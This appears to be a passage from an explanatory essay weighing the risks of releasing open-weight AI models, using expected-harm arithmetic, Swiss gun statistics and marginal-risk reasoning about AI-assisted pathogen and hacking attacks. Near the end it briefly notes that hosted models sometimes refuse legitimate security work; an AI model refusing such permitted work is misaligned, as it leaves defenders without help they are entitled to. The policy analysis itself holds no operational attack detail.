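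The basic model also assumes that everyone can use the weights as soon as they are published. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, and a criminal group might rent those more easily than a small hospital could. When Commey added delays before each group could use the weights to the starting values, immediate release with safeguards beat a head start only if defenders began using the AI model sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

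Commercial interests also influence developers' decisions about release. A company that sells hosted access may withhold too much, while one that wants its model to become the standard may release too readily, since other people bear most of the harm from misuse.

### How many failures a country can bear

Even if defenders gain more than attackers from most open models, one very bad attack could outweigh years of benefits. A simple formula helps to compare the risks:

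expected harm per year = number of holders × yearly chance of serious misuse × harm per misuse

Switzerland had about 2.3 million civilian guns in 2017, by the Small Arms Survey's estimate, and about 12 gun homicides in 2023, based on the United Nations homicide rate. If each gun counts as one holder, that is about one homicide a year for every 190,000 holders. This figure is crude because many owners have several guns and some killers use illegal ones. It also excludes suicides, which are far more common, to focus on harm to other people.

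The other rows of the table are hypothetical. They describe open models with as many holders as there are Swiss guns.

| Tool | Yearly chance of serious misuse per holder | Deaths per misuse | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss guns | 1 in 190,000 | 1 | 12 |
| Hypothetical model that rarely contributes to a death | 1 in 190,000 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Hypothetical model that helps someone make a pathogen | 1 in 190,000 | 10,000 | 120,000 |
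| The same pathogen model, with misuse a thousand times rarer | 1 in 190 million | 10,000 | 120 |

Switzerland accepts a misuse rate of one in 190,000 for guns. The same rate would be acceptable for the first hypothetical model but catastrophic for the pathogen model. Even in the last row, where an attack happens only about once in 80 years, the average is ten times the Swiss figure for guns. To match that figure, misuse would have to be 10,000 times rarer than with Swiss guns. No permit system is known to be that accurate, and an open release has no permit system at all.

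Averages also leave out how deaths are spread over time. Twelve deaths every year and 10,000 deaths once in about 800 years come to nearly the same average, but a government can learn from frequent small failures. Finland and the Czech Republic changed their gun laws after attacks that were terrible but limited. The first failure involving a pathogen could be the worst, so a government might have no smaller one to learn from beforehand.

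Scott Alexander expects a smaller AI-assisted biological attack to serve as a warning before a catastrophic one. In Astral Codex Ten, he points out that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, so an anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one. He thinks even that would be enough to bring about a ban.

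Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack before models can enable a huge one. If serious attempts happen once every five years on average, and models take two years to go from doubling an attack's deaths to multiplying them by a thousand, the chance of no attempt in those two years is about 67 percent. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent too, and that damage from hacking would alarm people anyway. Even so, the ban would have to come before anyone published the really dangerous model.

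### Marginal risk and how to measure it

The calculation for the pathogen model may overstate the harm from its release, because it attributes every death to the model when some attackers might have succeeded without it. It should count only the marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models, search engines, textbooks and ordinary tools. Similarly, after the Swiss army reform, a small rise in suicides by other methods offset part of the fall in gun suicides, so only the difference counts as lives saved.

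Suppose attackers with existing tools would carry out one attack per century that kills 10,000 people, an average of 100 deaths a year. A new model that made such attacks 1 percent more likely would add one death a year, far fewer than Swiss gun homicides, and its medical uses alone might save more people. A model that made them ten times as likely would add 900 deaths a year. The first model might well be worth releasing and the second almost certainly wouldn't be, even though the worst case for both is an attack that kills 10,000 people.

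Small increases in risk can still add up to a large one. If 20 releases each made an attack 5 percent more likely than before, the attack would end up more than two and a half times as likely as it was originally, though every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Testers should therefore also compare new models with what people could do at a fixed date in the past.

For biology, the most useful measurement would be a trial in which beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task. One group could use textbooks, the internet and existing models, while the other could also use the new model with its safeguards removed. The difference in how many finished the task would be a much better estimate of marginal risk than a comparison of the model's written answers with experts' answers.

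For hacking, Commey lists several quantities that nobody has measured well. Researchers need to know how long gangs and defenders each take to find a good substitute, how long defenders then take to install protection, and how many new attackers appear only because a model is public. They also need to know how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work and how quickly a provider makes exceptions. AISI's measured gap of four to seven months doesn't capture these quantities because it compares release dates, and a gang may be able to use a new open model the evening it is released while a hospital may need months to approve it.
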